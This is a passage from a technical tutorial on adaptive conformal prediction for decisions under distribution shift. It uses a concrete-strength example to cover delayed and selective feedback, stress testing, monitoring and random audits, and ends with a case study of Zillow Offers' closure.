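With a larger step, α(t) adjusts faster to a change but also moves more in response to chance. With γ = 0.005, the value in Gibbs and Candès's experiments, α(t) would fall from 0.1 to below zero after 23 misses in a row instead of three. In El Halabi and Brandt's simulations with stable data, raising γ from 0.001 to 0.128 worsened the interval score by about 7% without improving coverage. Larger steps did better after large jumps.

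Gibbs and Candès describe the trade-off with a bound for data whose conditions change at random among a set of states. Let D be the average change, from one step to the next, in the level that would give exactly the target coverage. Once the process has settled, the average squared gap between the true chance of a miss and α is at most

L · (D · (1 + γ)/γ + γ/2),

where L limits how fast the chance of a miss changes with the level. The first term is the cost of reacting slowly, and the second is the cost of reacting to chance. The two balance at about γ = √(2D), so γ = 0.05 suits a D of 0.00125. With L = 1, the bound is then 0.051, which still allows a typical gap of 23 percentage points. D is also unknown in practice. Several newer methods run a range of step sizes side by side and give more weight to those that have recently done well, and El Halabi and Brandt recommend combining them with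 delayed updates.

Recovery speed also depends on how many past errors are used to compute the quantile. In the same simulations, keeping 100 errors instead of 250 sped up recovery in 24 of 28 tests where the average error jumped. When the spread of the errors jumped instead, keeping 250 was faster in 27 of 35 tests. El Halabi and Brandt chose the best step size for each case in hindsight, so results in practice are likely to be somewhat worse.

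### Outcomes that arrive late

The builder has to wait 90 days for each strength result. At one mix a day, 90 bounds are always awaiting results, and a change in the cement will have affected all 90 by the time the first bad result arrives.

El Halabi and Brandt handle a delay of τ steps by running τ separate copies of ACI in turn. With τ = 90, each copy makes a decision every 90th day, by which time the result of its previous decision has arrived. The long-run guarantee still holds, but the limit on the error grows from 19/T to 19τ/T because each copy learns separately. For the builder, the limit is 1,710/T, so it would take about 47 years of daily mixes to guarantee a miss rate within 10 percentage points of the target.

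A single threshold that uses every result as it arrives has a better guarantee. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, adjust the allowance for error itself instead of the level α(t). For errors between 0 and B and a longest delay of d, the limit is

(B/η + d + 1) / T.

With B = 1, η = 0.05 and d = 90, the bound is 111/T, so the builder would get the same guarantee after about three years.

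However, a single threshold can overshoot. If half of the 90 waiting bounds fail, the allowance rises by 45 × 0.045 − 45 × 0.005 = 1.8, although 1 is enough to cover every possible error. The allowance then falls by 0.005 per hit, so it takes at least 160 days before the bound can affect a decision again. A smaller step reduces the overshoot but weakens the guarantee.

Late results help only if the cause of the errors lasts longer than the delay. El Halabi and Brandt compared the delay with the errors' memory, the time it takes for the correlation between errors to fall to about 37%. When each error depended directly on the one before, large steps worked best if the delay was much shorter than the memory, but if the delay was longer than the memory, the best step was usually close to the smallest they tried. A cold week will be over before the builder gets the 90-day strengths from that week,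 so reacting to them would be a mistake, but a permanent change of cement is still worth reacting to after 90 days.

A laboratory may have space for only a few specimens at a time, so it cannot follow every case. Wang and Simeone select the cases to follow at random and divide each update by the probability that its result is observed. If the laboratory follows one mix in five, each result counts five times. This keeps the updates right on average but makes them vary more.

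### Outcomes seen only when the advice is followed

Suppose the builder measures a new mix only after using it. In the ACI example, one miss lowered the bound to 34.6 MPa, and the builder switched to the proven mix. With no further strengths to measure, α(t) stays at 0.055, and the builder rejects every later mix with a prediction of 41 MPa, even if the miss was bad luck. After three misses, the infinite interval counts as a hit whatever the strength would have been, so α(t) rises without any measurements. But once α(t) reaches 0.005, the bound is finite again, at 30.7 MPa, and the updates stop because the builder still rejects the new mixes and has no strengths to check against the interval.

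*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists loans, school admissions and healthcare as other cases where decision-makers see outcomes only for the people they accept. Retraining on those outcomes does not show whether the rejections were right.

Conformal Decision Theory avoids getting stuck on the safe fallback because it uses the decision's loss, which is already known to be zero for the fallback. Each use of the proven mix narrows the builder's margin by 0.05 MPa, so the builder eventually tries a new mix again, whether or not the new mixes have improved. The method tends to allow failures up to the 5% target, so if every new mix now fails, the builder will still try about one in 20. The average payoff is then 0.05 × (−50) + 0.95 × (−2) = −4.4, compared with −2 for always using the proven mix.

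A direct remedy is to observe some rejected cases at random. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) recommends auditing them at a known rate that does not depend on the model's scores, since otherwise the cases with the worst scores might never be audited. The builder can do this cheaply by casting test specimens of one rejected mix in ten without building anything from them. Three good results, which would take about 30 rejected mixes on average, would raise α(t) from 0.055 to 0.07 and end the deadlock. If the builder divides these updates by the 10% audit rate to keep them right on average, γ has to be 0.005 to give the same step.

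A lender can learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid only by making the loan. If the builder likewise had to use a rejected mix to learn its strength, trying one with a 70% chance of being strong enough would have an expected payoff of −8 instead of −2. Trying 5% of the rejected mixes would lower the average payoff per rejection by 0.3.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder case, in which the learner never sees the outcome of any prediction it uses. At each step, the learner either gives a prediction set or asks for the true answer. If it asks at random in a share T^(−1/3) of T steps, expected coverage stays within an amount of order T^(−1/3) of the target, even when each question counts as a miss. That is 100 questions in 1,000 steps, or 10,000 in a million. Choosing when to ask based on past results cannot improve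 this rate in the worst case, although it may help when the data follow a pattern. The main results are for classification, but the method extends to continuous outcomes.

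## Testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards

The builder should test the model, the bound and the fallback together, because a good model can still be paired with a poor decision rule. Tests on past data show which decisions the whole layer would have made and what they would have earned. Monitoring after deployment shows whether those results still hold.

### Designing the stress tests

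Test cases should be new in the same way that deployment cases will be. If the builder expects to buy from new cement plants, the test should leave out every mix from one plant, train and calibrate on the others, and repeat this for each plant. For a fleet of machines, it should leave out whole machines. For forecasts, it should leave out whole periods and train only on earlier ones. As with the engine data described earlier, a random split would make the test too easy.

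A workable procedure has four steps:

1. Before looking at any test results, write down the decision rule, the payoffs and the results that would count as a pass.
2. Build several tests and order them by the severity of the shift, as Lawal and colleagues did with their three-step benchmark.
3. For each test, rerun the training and calibration without the held-out data. Record every action the decision layer takes and its payoff.
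4. Find the mildest test in which the layer earns less than always falling back, and don't use it under shifts that severe.

The builder could test first on randomly chosen mixes, then on a sample with extra high-ash mixes, then on whole plants left out of the training data. The hardest test should require extrapolating in age, for example by training on specimens up to 7 days old and predicting their strength at 28 days. Failing that test would be a clear warning, but passing it wouldn't guarantee good decisions at 90 days, because concrete may harden differently by then.

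The number of held-out units limits what these tests can show. A thousand specimens from five plants contain only five examples of a new plant. Even if the layer passes on all five, the share of plants where it would fail could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The test results can also become too optimistic once the developer has changed the layer in response to them, so it is worth keeping one plant or period back for a final check.

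### Scoring the decisions

Suppose the builder runs three of these tests, with these invented results per 100 mixes. The payoffs are still 10 for a new mix that is strong enough, −50 for one that is too weak, and −2 for the proven mix.

| Test | Abstention rate | Failures among accepted mixes | Average payoff, decision layer | Average payoff, always the new mix | Average payoff, always the proven mix |
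|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixes | 20% | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | +6.4 | +4 | −2 |
| New plants | 50% | 4 of 50 (8%) | +1.6 | −2 | −2 |
| Longer ages | 80% | 6 of 20 (30%) | −3.2 | −14 | −2 |

The layer does better in the first two tests than either always or never using the new mix. At longer ages it abstains on 80% of mixes and earns far more than always using the new mix, but less than never using it. A developer who compared it only with always using the new mix would miss this. The failure rate would also look harmless, at 6%, because it is calculated over all 100 mixes, including those where the layer abstained. A layer can also be too cautious, so that it rarely fails but earns less than always acting because the gains it misses exceed the losses it avoids.

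The builder should also compute the failure rate and payoff for subgroups, such as each plant or each range of ash content. With many small subgroups, the worst result will often look bad by chance. If ten subgroups have 20 accepted mixes each and a true failure rate of 5%, there is a 54% chance that at least one will have an observed failure rate of 15% or more. Choosing the subgroups in advance and retesting the worst one on fresh data guards against overreacting to a chance result.

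### The shift that hurts decisions most

A stress test based on squared error may identify the wrong shift. Suppose the builder accepts every mix with a predicted strength above 35 MPa and has two kinds of mix. The model predicts 60 MPa for the first kind, whose true strength is equally likely to be 50 or 70 MPa. It predicts 37 MPa for the second, whose true strength is equally likely to be 33 or 41 MPa.

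| Deployment mixes | Mean squared error (MPa²) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each kind | 58 | −5 |
| 90% predicted at 60 MPa | 92 | +7 |
| 90% predicted at 37 MPa | 24 | −17 |

The model's errors on the first kind are large, but none of them changes the decision. Its errors on the second kind are small and fall on both sides of the threshold. A shift towards the second kind cuts the squared error by more than half but more than triples the losses.

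Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024), in *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, compared worst-case shifts on US census data. Their models predicted employment, income in dollars, or whether income was above $50,000, and a decision-maker in each state used the predictions to allocate limited help. A shift could change the weight of each person within a state and of each state, up to a set limit. For each model, the researchers searched for the most damaging shift under several measures, some based only on prediction errors, such as squared error, and others on the quality of the allocation. They then scored each worst-case shift on all the other measures.

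In general, the shift that did the most harm by one measure did less harm by the others. In the test with the $50,000 threshold, one decision was to help a fixed number of people in each state. For this decision, the shift that was worst for accuracy caused only 14% as much decision loss as the worst shift. Even changing the cost of helping each person could affect which shift was worst.

The 14% comes from a classification task, but the pattern was similar when the models predicted income in dollars. The worst shift for squared error gave more weight to people with larger errors. The worst shift for the decision gave more weight to poor people and to better-off people whose predicted incomes were much too low, since the money then went to the wrong group. High earners got little weight, even if their errors were large, as long as their predicted incomes were too high for them to receive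 help.

These shifts were made by reweighting people already in the data, so they don't cover extrapolation. The search was also approximate. In small problems, where Ren and colleagues could compare it with a standard solver, 87% of the searches reached more than 80% of the solver's value, and all reached more than 60%.

The builder's decisions don't share a budget, so a simpler search is enough. For each group of held-out mixes, the builder can compute the payoff lost compared with the better of the two actions, then give more weight to the groups with the largest losses.

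### What to monitor without outcomes

The builder waits 90 days for each strength result but sees the recipes and the decision layer's actions immediately. Three signals are available from the first day:

- **Inputs.** The signs of a shift are a classifier that easily separates recent recipes from the calibration recipes, and a falling effective sample size.
- **Abstention rate.** If the layer abstained on 20% of cases in testing and now handles 200 independent cases a week, the weekly rate should vary by about 3 percentage points. A week at 30% is therefore unlikely to be chance.
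- **Interval width.** Wider intervals can mean that the new inputs are less familiar or that their outcomes are noisier.

An alarm from one of these signals is a reason to investigate, not proof that decisions have become worse. With 20 signals that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given week, the builder should expect about one false alarm a week.

The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence, because a change of cement can leave all three signals unchanged. A fall in the abstention rate is also worth investigating, because the model may have become confident for the wrong reason.

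### Outcomes and random audits

Conditional shift can be detected only from measured outcomes. The most sensitive check is usually the average signed error, because it uses the size of every error rather than just counting failures. If errors have a standard deviation of 4 MPa, the average over ten mixes has a standard error of about 1.3 MPa. A 4 MPa loss of strength would therefore be clearly detectable after ten results, even if few of those mixes fell below 35 MPa.

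The failure rate still matters because it determines the payoff. To estimate it fairly, the builder should measure every case in a random sample of accepted cases. Complaints and inspections of suspicious cases reveal problems but don't give the failure rate.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5% and n = 60, this chance is 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046. So if 60 audited cases contain no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 5%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after n cases without a failure is about 3/n.

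One failure among the 60 would raise the limit to 7.7%. An audit that tolerates some failures has to be larger:

| Failures allowed | Cases needed to show a rate below 20% | Cases needed to show a rate below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 59 |
| 1 | 22 | 93 |
| 2 | 30 | 124 |

The builder must choose the row before starting, because adding cases after each failure until the audit passes would make the stated confidence too high. The smallest audit is also hard to pass. A layer with a true failure rate of 2% has a 30% chance of passing an audit that allows no failures in 60 cases, but a 55% chance of passing one that allows two in 124.

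These limits apply only to the population and period from which the cases came. An audit of all accepted mixes gives little information about a small subgroup, which needs its own sample. It gives no information about rejected mixes or about the top-ranked recipe from a search. The top-ranked recipe needs the separate audit of selected winners described earlier.

While the model is in use, the builder could audit five accepted mixes a month. If the failure rate jumped to 30%, five audits would have an 83% chance of finding at least one failure, though the results would arrive 90 days later. Automatic adjustment can widen the bounds after failures, but someone still has to find the cause.

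| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Good results on random splits, poor results on new plants | Training and calibration data share plants | Calibrate on whole plants and collect data from more of them |
| Correct coverage overall, many failures among accepted cases | The rule selects over-predictions | Control the failure rate among accepted cases |
| More abstention and unfamiliar inputs | Covariate shift or extrapolation | Reweight if the data overlap, otherwise measure new cases |
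| Normal inputs, but errors mostly in one direction | Conditional shift | Fall back, then recalibrate or retrain on new outcomes |
| Few failures, but a lower payoff than always acting | Too much caution | Recompute the break-even probability |

### The closure of Zillow Offers

In 2018, the US property company Zillow began buying homes for cash, renovating them and reselling them through its Zillow Offers business. On an earnings call on 2 November 2021, Zillow (2021) said that this required accurate forecasts of prices three to six months ahead. The company aimed to keep its return within two percentage points of breaking even. Its return was 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021, but it expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth.

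Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, said on the call that the forecasts had not kept up with rapid price growth in the first half of the year. Prices kept rising in the second half, but much more slowly. Meanwhile, the company had decided to buy faster, and in the third quarter it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It was therefore buying homes much faster than it was learning the results of earlier purchases. A renovation backlog added to the risk, because homes held for longer need forecasts that reach further ahead.

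Zillow (2021) announced on the day of the call that it would close the business. It had written down the value of its homes by $304 million and expected another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter. That forecast was also wrong, this time because it was too pessimistic. Zillow (2022) reported fourth-quarter write-downs of $93 million, because homes resold for more than it had expected. It still lost an average of $24,738 per home sold that quarter, or 6.19% of revenue, before interest.

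In its annual report, Zillow reported a write-down of $407.9 million for 2021, which it attributed to unintentionally paying more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. The segment that contained Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax. This loss included running costs and the cost of closing the business, so forecast errors don't explain all of it. The company also planned to cut about a quarter of its workforce.

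The same annual report gives a median error of 2.65% for the Zestimate, the company's estimate of a home's current value, on homes listed for sale. Even if the resale price forecasts had been equally accurate, nobody could have judged from that number whether the business was safe. Independent errors of about 4% per home would shrink to 0.04% when averaged over 9,680 homes, so a swing of about 12 percentage points in the return suggests a cause that affected many homes at once, such as the market or a company-wide pricing change. Testing on whole held-out quarters can reveal this kind of error, but only if the past contains a similar shock.

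Rich Barton, the chief executive, said on the call that the company had relied on historical data and many simulations, but had not modelled such a market as possible. Inman (2021) quoted him as saying that the error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible". When the company added this volatility to its business model, it found that a larger operation could at some point put the whole company at risk.

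The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) went further than these statements, concluding that Zillow had misread the pandemic housing market and overpaid. Fortune (2021) cited Bank of America data on sales of homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000, which seemed to be Zillow's main range. Annual growth in the number sold fell from 48% in May to about 3%. This is consistent with Parker's account of a slowing market, but it measures sales, not Zillow's forecasts.

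The algorithm's role is in dispute. Investors suing Zillow allege that managers raised its offers by as much as 7% to catch up with competitors, according to a 2024 court order reprinted in Zillow's *Appendix* (2026). In *Brief in Opposition*, Jaeger (2026) argues for the investors that these increases, not better models, drove the surge in purchases. Zillow's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) instead describes manual adjustments meant to make the algorithm more accurate. The courts have allowed the investors to sue as a group but have not decided whether the allegation is true. As of August 2026, the trial was scheduled for September 2027.

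If the allegation is true, some of the loss came from people overriding the model rather than from its forecasts. Developers can separate these two sources of loss in their own systems by recording the model's recommendation, the final action and the outcome for every case.

A more recent case leaves the same question open. Bloomberg Law's *Opendoor’s $39 Million Investor Settlement Gets Final Court Nod* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge approved a $39 million settlement of claims that Opendoor, another company that buys and resells homes, had misled investors about its pricing algorithm. The settlement did not establish how accurate the algorithm was.
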